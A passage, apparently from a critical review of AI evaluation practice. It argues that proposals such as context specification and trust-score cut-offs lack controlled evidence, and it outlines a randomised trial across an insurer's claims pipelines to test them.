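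The reasoning behind context specification, the four-level framework and utility measurement is plausible and has some support from other fields, but the papers that present them include no controlled comparison showing that they lead to better decisions about AI. The same is true of numerical cut-offs, such as Caban's, for deciding when a score is trustworthy.

The advice on institutions and incident reporting rests mainly on an analogy with medicine and transport, which is limited because a drug keeps the same formula after approval, while a provider can update the model inside a pipeline overnight. Regulators of AI pipelines would need a rule for when a change requires a new test. That rule would be hard to write because even small changes can matter.

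An organisation with many similar pipelines could test some of this advice directly. For example, an insurance group with 20 claims pipelines in different countries could randomly assign half of them to its usual tests and half to tests designed through context specification, and have each team predict its pipeline's success rate in real use. After three months, experts who don't know which method a team used would review 500 random claims from each pipeline. If context specification, the more expensive method, produced predictions no closer to the experts' results and hadn't uncovered other problems, the group could skip the interviews.
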